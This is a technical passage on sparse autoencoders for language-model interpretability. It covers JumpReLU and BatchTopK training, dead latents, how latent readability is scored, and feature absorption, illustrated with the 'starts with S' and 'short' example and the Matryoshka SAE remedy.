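With a ReLU, an encoder can't adjust which latents are active without also changing their values. Interference from other features often gives a latent a small positive pre-activation when its own feature is absent. The encoder can remove these false positives by lowering the latent's bias, but that lowers its true activations by the same amount. JumpReLU avoids this by giving each latent a threshold θ. It sets pre-activations below θ to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. A Gated SAE whose gates and magnitudes share their directions computes the same function, but *Jumping Ahead* trains the threshold with an L0 penalty instead of L1.

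This needs a way around the missing gradient. For any single input, a tiny change in θ almost always has no effect. For the average over many inputs, it does. If we raise θ slightly, the latent switches off on the few inputs whose pre-activations were just above it. Each of those inputs saves the penalty λ but has a larger reconstruction error. The average loss therefore changes at the rate

(average extra error at the threshold − λ) × p(θ)

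where p(θ) is the density of inputs whose pre-activation is close to θ. In the example with one latent, dropping a value of θ adds an error of θ², so the threshold settles where θ² = λ. That is exactly the cut-off in the L0 row of the table above.

To estimate this rate from a batch, Rajamanoharan and colleagues count only the inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. They replace the true slope of the jump, which is useless, with an artificial one that is non-zero inside the window, a substitution called a straight-through estimator. A window that is too narrow catches few inputs and gives noisy estimates, while one that is too wide gives biased estimates. The researchers used a width of 0.001, after scaling the activations to a standard size. Shrinkage does not return because the penalty changes only the thresholds, and the weights train only for reconstruction.

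The JumpReLU paper compares SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. At any given L0, JumpReLU's reconstructions were more faithful than the Gated SAE's and as good as TopK's or slightly better. The paper calls this "a mild improvement". JumpReLU also takes less compute to train than the other two, since it needs neither the Gated SAE's second decoding pass nor TopK's search for the largest entries.

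However, JumpReLU SAEs, like TopK SAEs, have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary even in the worst case. But 0.06% of 131,000 latents is about 79, and if each is active on at least 10% of tokens, the average token would have about eight or more of them active. With an L0 below 100, a reader would see them very often.

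### BatchTopK: a limit on the average

JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, but the researcher has to find a suitable λ by trial and error. TopK avoids that search because the researcher sets the number of active latents, k, directly, but k is the same for every input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) combines the two advantages by applying the limit to a whole batch. For n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations, wherever they occur in the batch.

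Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, with pre-activations (5, 4, 3, 0.2) and (2, 0.3, 0.1, 0). TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token, and 2 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first token and only 2 for the second. Both methods keep an average of two per token, but BatchTopK keeps the first token's 3 instead of the second token's much smaller 0.3.

*Priors in Time* (2025) compares TopK and BatchTopK by the multiplier that enforces each one's limit on active latents, which acts like λ in an L0 penalty. TopK in effect uses a different λ for each input, set so that exactly k latents improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh their penalty. BatchTopK uses a single λ for the whole batch, so an input with more to describe gets more latents.

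BatchTopK makes a token's code depend on the other tokens in its batch. To avoid this after training, BatchTopK SAEs switch to a fixed threshold. Bussmann and colleagues set it by taking the smallest value that survived the selection in each batch and averaging over a number of batches. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all its latents.

Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 and 64. It reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models. On GPT-2 Small it also beat JumpReLU at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but when the reconstructions replaced the model's activations, BatchTopK's harmed the model's predictions less only at k = 16. The number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active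 latents were the marker that opens every text, which contains almost no information. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people can read the latents, but they expected no loss of readability because the design is so close to TopK.

They present direct control of L0 as an advantage over JumpReLU, and it does save trial runs. But the two methods are more similar than this comparison suggests, because *Jumping Ahead* had already described a variant of its penalty, λ(L0 / target − 1)², which steers training towards a chosen L0.

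### What researchers use now

All these designs date from 2024 or earlier, and none has replaced the others. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models to compare the ReLU version with L1 and the Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU versions. Their target L0 ranged from about 50 to 820. Studies like this one still include the original ReLU version with L1 mainly as a point of reference.

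Researchers who need an SAE for some other purpose now commonly use BatchTopK. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding where one language model outperforms another, uses it to control the average L0 directly rather than through an L1 penalty. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies it to a network that generates molecules. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies how long latents stay active over a text, uses it to train every SAE in the paper, then switches to a fixed threshold after training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same switch. This is a small sample, but it suggests that by 2026 many researchers preferred limiting the number of active latents to tuning an L1 penalty.

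### Dead latents

A latent that stops being active on any input is dead, and the training step contains nothing to bring it back. Consider the gradient for its decoder direction, which is

−2z(x − x̂)

where z is the latent's value. If z is 0, so is the gradient. The encoder weights fare no better, because the ReLU is flat below zero and a small change in a negative pre-activation leaves the output as it was. In a TopK SAE the same goes for any latent outside the k largest. A latent that is inactive on every input therefore gets no gradient at all, however badly the SAE reconstructs the activations. It can recover only by accident, for example if changes to the shared vector b happen to lift its pre-activation.

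Latents are especially likely to die in wide, sparse SAEs. With 2 million latents and a k of 32, the average latent is active on one token in 62,500, so even a live latent seldom gets a gradient. In a GPT-2 SAE of this size, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no precautions. They also cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Dead latents waste computation and make the reconstruction substantially worse, because they leave the SAE with a much smaller usable dictionary.

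The older remedy is resampling, in which researchers periodically look for latents that have been inactive for some time during training and give them new starting weights. Bricken and colleagues used a version of this. *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, an online post that presents SAEs trained on their recipe, calls their scheme "wacky". Resampling is still in use. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* resamples every 10 passes through the data, starting at pass 20, and replaces at most 2% of latents each time.

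Gao and colleagues instead added a term called AuxK to the loss. It treats a latent as dead if it has not been active in the last 10 million tokens. For each input, the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, are used on their own to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. The squared difference between that error and its reconstruction is added to the loss with a small weight, usually 1/32. This gives the dead latents a gradient again, which moves them towards whatever the rest of the dictionary is missing. AuxK adds about 10% to the computation.

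They also initialized each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so every latent began by detecting the direction it adds to the reconstruction. With both measures, 7% of latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead. In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

Dead latents remain a problem at very low L0. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts and found dead latents only at k = 16, the lowest setting. All of them had revived by the end of training. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, dead latents became more common in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15, despite the auxiliary loss. They were more common still in Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

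*SynthSAEBench* found that many of its "dead" latents still activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive, and took this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution. In real text, a latent may also activate rarely because its feature is rare. A latent that perfectly detects something occurring once in 20 million tokens would usually be counted as dead in a test on 10 million. A count of dead latents can therefore include both training failures and accurate detectors of very rare features.

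## Are sparse codes easier to describe than what they replace?

Researchers test readability separately because L0 and reconstruction error don't measure it. Latents generally score higher than neurons on these tests. It is less clear that lowering L0 keeps improving readability, or that a high score means the label is right.

### Scoring a label

Researchers can score a latent's label, whether a person or a language model wrote it, by giving the label and new passages to a judge, usually another language model. The judge predicts which passages activate the latent.

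Suppose the label is "legal terms" and the judge receives 100 new passages, of which 50 activate the latent and 50 do not. The judge picks 45 of the activating passages and 5 of the others. That makes it right about 90 passages, for a score of 0.90, while guessing would give about 0.50. With the label "formal writing", it might pick all 50 activating passages and 20 of the others, for a score of 0.80. With "court rulings", it might pick 30 of the activating passages and none of the others, which also gives 0.80. We can't tell from the score alone whether a label is too broad or too narrow.

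The even split also makes the label look more accurate than it would on ordinary text. If the latent is active on one ordinary passage in 1,000, then 100 of every 100,000 passages activate it. A judge with the same error rates as in the "legal terms" example would pick 90 of those 100 but also 9,990 of the others, so fewer than 1% of its picks would be correct.

Researchers also vary what the judge predicts. Cunningham and colleagues used simulation, in which the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This takes a lot of computation and a capable model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues proposed less demanding methods in *Automatically interpreting millions of features in large language models* (2024). In detection, the judge only predicts whether a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it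 is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eight tests, includes a widely used version of detection. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a language model writes the label from 15 short passages. Ten contain the latent's strongest activations, and the other five are sampled with a weighting towards strong activations. The judge is then given 14 new passages, of which two have very strong activations, two come from the weighted sampling, and ten are chosen at random. The score is the share of passages the judge classifies correctly.

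If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that picks nothing gets 10 out of 14 right, a score of 0.71, without using the label. A score of 0.80 on this test is therefore much less impressive than 0.80 on a test with an even split. Each mistake also lowers the score by 0.07, so the score of a single latent is a rough measurement.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call a latent readable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell passages that activate it from passages that don't. A readable latent can still fail a test based on labels if its label is bad. Paulo and Belrose also question whether a readable latent must have a meaning that fits into a short phrase.

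In 2018, Subramanian and colleagues tested sparse word embeddings with an adapted form of word intrusion, a test that Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for topic models, which are programs that group words by subject. For one entry of an embedding, the tester might take the words with the highest values, such as "violin", "cello", "flute" and "oboe", and add a word with a low value, such as "tractor". If people reliably pick out the added word, the entry has a theme they recognise, whether or not they can name it.

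Paulo and Belrose use sets of five 32-token passages instead of single words. Four passages activate the latent with similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. They mark the activating tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out. Guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time.

Two specialists trained TopK SAEs with a k of 32 on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, and took the intruder test themselves on 56 latents. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. The result shows that most of these latents had a theme that someone could detect without a label, though two specialists are not a sample of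 ordinary readers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, took the same test. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, although it rated most latents as less readable than the humans did. The human scores correlated less strongly with scores from the methods that use labels, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Detection scores therefore account for only about a quarter of the variation in how readable the two researchers found the latents.

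Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five passages activate the same latent, but the intruder activates it more or less strongly than the others. If a latent only marked whether one concept was present, the five passages would look alike and a judge would be right about 20% of the time. When four passages had the strongest activations and the intruder had the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. So for many latents, a weak activation doesn't mean the same thing as a strong one.

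People usually write labels from strong activations. In the SAEBench procedure, two thirds of the passages used to write each label are the strongest available, as are half of the activating passages used to test it. A label can therefore score well while describing only the latent's strongest activations. The problem is worse for some latents than others. In the original intruder test, weak activations were harder overall, but scores for the most readable latents stayed above 75% even at the lowest strengths.

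### Latents against neurons

Paulo and Belrose tested only SAE latents, so their 65% doesn't show whether latents are more readable than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues used automated scores to compare their latents with directions identified by other methods, and found the latents more readable.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe neurons and SAE latents and to rate the interpretability of each from 0 to 100. The researchers trained the SAEs on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using the L1 recipe of Bricken and colleagues. For each neuron or latent, participants saw the tokens on which it was most active, the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched it off, and passages shaded according to its activity.

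The researchers sampled some units at random. They chose others for their large effect on one of two tasks, making a verb agree with its subject and predicting someone's profession from a short biography. The mean ratings were:

| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on predicting professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

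The row for random units is the fairest general comparison, and in it latents lead neurons by 20 points. The other rows are more encouraging for explaining a particular behaviour, because choosing units by their effect raised the ratings of latents considerably but hardly changed those of neurons.

Still, a random latent scored only a little over half of the available points. The participants were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, recruited from a Slack channel. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a more varied group would probably have given more varied ratings.

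A rating measures how clear a unit seems, not whether the description is correct. Participants often described the subject of the passages, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. Someone could make that mistake and still give the latent a high rating.

The choice of neurons may have widened the gap. Marks and colleagues call any entry of an activation vector a "neuron", even if it doesn't come directly out of a nonlinear function such as a ReLU, so there was less reason to expect features to line up with individual neurons. Work from 2026 has reopened the question of how readable neurons are. The meaning of the latents' scores is also in doubt, because SAEs trained on networks with random weights can score about as well.

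### Does a lower L0 make latents more readable?

If sparsity makes a code readable, readability should rise as L0 falls. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs covered seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 from about 20 to 1,000. They conclude that a lower L0 "often helps" readability. Readability scores also generally rose with the number of latents, for every design.

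Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 90 SAEs, which all had about 16,000 latents. Scores were highest at low L0, particularly for the TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU designs, and declined gradually as L0 rose from about 50 to 820. Neither study tested L0 values far below those researchers normally use, so they don't show whether readability would keep rising as a code approached the lookup table with an L0 of 1. It might, because a latent that is active on only one phrase is very easy to label, but that would be a poor reason to prefer such a code.

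Karvonen and colleagues found that raising L0 improves other properties, giving more faithful reconstructions and cleaner control over separate attributes. One of their tests changes latents so that the language model treats Paris as a city in Japan, then checks that it still treats French as the language spoken there. A moderate L0 sometimes worked best for finding a single latent that matches a given concept, such as a profession. They recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable compromise, which gives up some readability to improve these other properties.

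Lower L0 and wider dictionaries both make the average latent active on fewer tokens, which may explain both trends. The share of tokens on which the average latent is active equals L0 divided by the number of latents. With 65,536 latents, that is about 0.03% at an L0 of 20 and 1% at an L0 of 640. A latent that is rarely active may be more specific, and so easier to describe.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives some support for this explanation. It applies intruder tests to an SAE for a protein model. The first comparison matched latents by how often they were active and used a band of frequently active ones, almost none of which had a clear meaning. The researchers then concentrated on rarer latents.

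The scoring method may also favour rare latents. In the SAEBench procedure, a random passage is 21 tokens long and counts as activating if the latent is clearly active anywhere in it. If activations were spread evenly over latents and tokens, fewer than 1 in 100 random passages would activate a latent at an L0 of 20, but nearly 1 in 5 would at an L0 of 640. The judge that never picks any passages would score 0.71 at the lower L0 and 0.58 at the higher one. The effect on a typical latent is probably smaller, because real activations cluster and a few latents are much more active than the rest, but some of the improvement at low L0 could still come from the test itself.

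Readability can also change while L0 stays the same. *MetaSAEs* (2026) compares two BatchTopK SAEs, both with an L0 of 64, one of which was trained with an extra penalty that discourages latents that can be broken down into others. The penalty raised the mean fuzzing score from 0.230 to 0.248. With so many latents, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and the score rose in only 51.6% of the paired comparisons.

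### How stable are the scores?

Small differences like this raise the question of how much a score depends on the details of the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four of these details: the text collection, the random sample of passages, the language model that writes the labels, and the wording of the labels. They used four methods to score about 250 latents per experiment, from SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

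For every method and both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. With simulation on Pythia-160M, the random sample of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the design for less than 7%. The size and direction of the differences between designs also depended on the method. For example, ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had a small to medium difference in simulation scores but almost none in fuzzing scores.

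Scores for individual latents were even less reliable. With simulation or detection, the ten highest-scoring latents on one sample of passages overlapped with the ten highest on another no more than expected by chance. Some variation between collections of text is reasonable, since a latent for programming code may be hard to recognise on Wikipedia. But the rankings also disagreed between two collections of general web text, the Pile and C4.

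Averages were more stable. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. We would expect this if much of the variation is random error. For example, if a judge has a 90% chance of classifying each of 14 passages correctly, the score for one latent will typically be off by about 0.08. Over 1,000 latents, the errors mostly cancel, and the average will typically be off by less than 0.003.

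These results matter most for two common uses of the scores: ranking SAE designs by small differences and choosing the most readable latents for further study. They are less informative about the gap between latents and neurons, because van der Ben and colleagues compared SAEs only with one another. The researchers also tested whether the scores are consistent, which is a weaker requirement than measuring readability correctly, since a test could give the same score every time and still miss an important kind of error.

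### Passages that fit the label but leave the latent inactive

A judge can get a perfect score with an overly broad label because of how researchers choose the test passages. Suppose a latent is active on only half of all passages about watermelons, and its label is "watermelons". Every activating passage in the test mentions watermelons, and the others are chosen at random, so they almost certainly don't. The judge gets a perfect score, although the label is wrong about the half of watermelon passages that don't activate the latent, which almost never appear in the test.

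Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, look for this error directly. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it. They give 15 activating passages to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten similar ones, and estimate sensitivity as the share of new passages that activate the latent. They don't use a label because a vague one could lead the language model to write passages unlike those that activate the latent.

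Their main example is an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 1 million latents and an L0 of 107. Of the 2,061 latents they scored, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these readable latents, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. The correlation between readability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

The language model may have written bad passages. To check, the researchers asked human raters, including at least one of themselves, to compare passages with a latent's activating examples without knowing where each passage came from. They concentrated on latents with high readability scores. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the latent, the raters judged 79% to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. So, as far as the raters could tell, most of the failures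 came from the latents.

Tian and colleagues say that "many" readable latents have poor sensitivity. In their data, the share is 6% if poor means a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. They scored only about a fifth of the latents they sampled. They left out latents with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped being active when they shortened the passages. The share for the whole dictionary could therefore be quite different.

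Sensitivity was lower in SAEs with larger dictionaries. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 among SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 among those with 1 million. At a fixed dictionary size, SAEs with a lower L0 had somewhat lower sensitivity. Wide dictionaries and low L0 tend to raise the readability score, but they also tend to make latents more likely to miss cases that seem to belong to them. The same trends appeared across seven SAE designs, though with more noise.

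*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that are active on a noun but become inactive when an adjective is added. Someone who reads only a latent's label has little warning of this behavior. The automated interpretability scores of these latents showed only a weak tendency to be lower than those of latents that stayed active. This matters if a latent is used as a detector. A latent labeled "harmful requests" may be active only on harmful requests, and so earn an excellent score, yet miss many of them.

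### Readability and steering

Researchers can also use a latent to steer a language model, by adding the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more readable latents are better for steering. They measured the readability of each of their 90 SAEs as the average score of 100 of its latents.

They also used the same latents to steer the language model while it followed ordinary instructions. A judge then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, related to the instruction, and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0. Without any selection of latents, the average steering score on the three language models was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2.

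Wang and colleagues compared every pair of SAEs and counted how often the more readable one also steered better. They report this as Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the readability and steering rankings always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they always disagree. Across all SAEs, τ was 0.298, so the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

The link was much stronger among sparse codes:

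| Approximate L0 | Kendall's τ between readability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so only the value at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. The six values average 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. This suggests that part of the overall link may come from L0 itself, if lower values improve both readability and steering. Among SAEs with the same L0, readability is at best a weak guide to which one to use.

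The researchers then selected the latents that most changed the language model's confidence in its next token, which roughly doubled the steering scores, to between 0.29 and 0.40. They report that the link between readability and usefulness disappears after this selection, but their measurement doesn't quite support that. They compared readability with the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering score, and found a τ of −0.07. A small improvement can be a large percentage gain for an SAE that steered badly at first, so we can't tell from this whether the more readable SAEs steered better after selection.

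The study also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a readable latent steers better than an unreadable one from the same dictionary. That link may be weak too, because the readability score depends on which inputs activate a latent, while steering depends on how its decoder direction affects the rest of the network.

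## Why do sparse latents miss cases that their labels cover?

A latent can have an excellent readability score and still be inactive on many texts that its label covers. The sparsity penalty is a more basic explanation for this than poor training. If a specific feature occurs only together with a more general one, an SAE can lower its penalty by leaving the general latent off when the specific one is active. For example, a latent for words that start with S may stay off for "short" if that word has its own latent. A larger dictionary gives the SAE more opportunities to do this.

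### How general latents split

Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes and found that one general latent in a smaller SAE sometimes splits into several narrower latents in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. One small SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 text that encodes ASCII characters.

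Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both labels are accurate, and a reader can easily combine them.

Splitting is more of a problem when no general latent remains. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for full stops, commas and question marks. The language model may well use the general category, but no latent represents it any more. The decoder direction of each narrow latent includes some of the "punctuation" direction instead.

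Latents miss these cases because the sparsity penalty favors activating fewer latents. An SAE can represent a comma with two latents, "punctuation" and "comma", or with one latent whose direction includes both. A small dictionary has too few latents to give every punctuation mark its own, but a large one has enough, and the general "punctuation" latent is then no longer needed.

Thousands of words start with S, and even a large dictionary has separate latents for only some of them, so it still has a general latent for words that start with S. But the general latent fails to fire on some of the words that have their own latents. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latents absorb the general feature's direction.

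### Why the penalty rewards absorption

Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for the word "short". If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation vector is p for most words that start with S and p + c for "short", so c never occurs without p.

Compare an SAE whose two decoder directions are p and c with one whose directions are p and (p + c)/√2:

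| | p and c | p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for other S words | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, √2) |
| L0 on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

All the decoder directions have length 1, so the lower L1 doesn't come from making them longer. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the dictionary without c for any λ above zero. Shrinkage would change the values slightly but not their order.

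To produce these codes, the "starts with S" latent has to be active on p and inactive on p + c. The encoder weights p − c do this:

(p − c) · p = 1 − 0 = 1

(p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0

The weights √2c give the "short" latent its values of 0 and √2. So the "starts with S" latent has a negative encoder weight on "short", which switches it off for that word. Its decoder direction is still exactly p, so looking only at the decoder would not reveal the problem.

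Training changes weights in small steps, so it also matters whether the loss falls all the way from one solution to the other. Chanin and colleagues prove that it does. They move gradually from separate latents to full absorption by changing a number δ from 0 to 1, with encoder weights p − δc and c, and decoder directions p and c + δp. The reconstruction is perfect throughout, while the L1 on "short" falls steadily as 2 − δ. Their proof lets the decoder direction c + δp grow longer than 1, which lowers the L1 by itself. But if we rescale that direction to length 1, the L1 is

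1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which also falls at every step, from 2 to 1.41. Gradient descent therefore has no barrier to cross.

A small experiment in the same paper shows that latents can miss cases because of how features occur together. The researchers made artificial activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE on them with four latents and an L1 penalty. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs, and each of the others on 5%. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The common feature's latent was now inactive whenever that rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent had a decoder direction that combined the two. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

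Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the common feature varied, its latent had a value of 1.00 if the feature occurred alone at full strength, but only 0.22 if the rarer feature was also present. With both features present, the latent was off when the common feature's strength dropped to 0.75. Someone who used the latent's value to measure the common feature would therefore think the feature was nearly absent when it was at full strength.

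Replacing the penalty with a limit on active latents doesn't necessarily help. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE with a k of 2, trained on 12 artificial features, one of which occurred only with another. With the probabilities they chose, an average input contained 2.14 features, slightly above the limit. Absorbing the general feature reduced the average number of latents the SAE needed to 1.90. A larger k would have removed the pressure to absorb in this experiment, but in a real network nobody knows how many features are active.

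### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs by studying spelling, where every token has a known correct answer. Most of their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. From this collection, they used the SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, at many values of L0. They also trained L1 SAEs on two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model.

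The prompts gave the first letters of a few words and then asked for the first letter of another, such as "dog". The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that last word. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from activations with known answers, and here it tests whether the activations contain information about the first letter. For each letter, the researchers also found the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe. None of the SAEs had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did.

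For example, in an SAE for layer 3 with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S tokens it activated on with the share of its activations that were on S tokens, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

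The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But on "short", latent 1085 was about five times as active as latent 6510 normally was, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other latent did. This large effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, so the model was using the absorbed part of the latent to spell the word.

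To count such cases automatically, they used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. Start with the best one, and add another if it raises the F1 score of a classifier by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase letters.
2. Find the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive.
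3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's preference for the correct letter over the others.
4. Count the token as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest contribution has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its contribution exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. It probably understates the problem, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The metric also works only up to layer 17. In later layers, the model has already copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, so changing latents at the original word has little effect.

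### Why tuning doesn't remove it

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with a lower L0, as we would expect from the worked example. They found no obvious pattern across layers.

Raising L0 reduces these exceptions but adds false positives. At low L0, the first-letter latents were usually right when active but missed many tokens, while at high L0 they missed fewer but were often active on tokens that start with other letters. Averaged across letters, the best compromise was an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available.

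A smaller dictionary has less room for latents like the one for "short", but it also leaves out features that a larger dictionary would represent. These settings change how often absorption happens, but absorption still lowers the loss.

### What a reader of the label would miss

People label a latent from text on which it is active, so every example for latent 6510 would fit "starts with S", and "short" could never appear among them. A fully accurate label would have to list the exceptions, which nobody could guess from the concept.

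The label of latent 1085, "The word 'short'", is misleading in a different way. It correctly describes when the latent is active but omits that the latent also gives the model the word's first letter. A reader trying to explain how the model spells "short" might look for an active latent about spelling, find none, and conclude that the information was missing.

The same problem affects attempts to change the model's behaviour. Switching off the "starts with S" latent to remove the feature leaves it in place for "short". In a related experiment, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a token's first letter and switched on another letter's. In the best SAEs this often changed the model's answer, but the effect varied widely around the average, from a complete change for some tokens to none for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, but they did not test whether it was the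 cause.

Missed cases are unusually easy to find when a latent's label is about a word's first letter, because a list of words is enough to find them all. No such list exists for a latent labelled "deception". A reader would need another method to find the cases it misses, and if that method found deception reliably, they might not need the latent.

### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE changes the training objective so that general latents must reconstruct the input without the specific ones. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B. The loss adds up five reconstruction errors, computed using the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents and all 65,536.

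Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is not. If the first latent is active on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs p and misses only c, for a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the small dictionary misses both, and the error is 2. With λ = 1, leaving the latent off would reduce the L1 penalty by only 0.59, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss.

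In the Gemma experiments, which used BatchTopK rather than an L1 penalty, the absorption rate at an L0 of 40 was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while the ordinary one spread the information over three.

Bussmann and colleagues also studied SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and one for female names that was also active on "Lily".

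The Matryoshka SAE made these gains but explained less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. At larger values of L0, though, the two designs' reconstructions harmed the model's predictions about equally when they replaced its activations.

The two designs also had comparable scores on automated interpretability, the usual test of readability, although one had almost ten times the absorption rate of the other.

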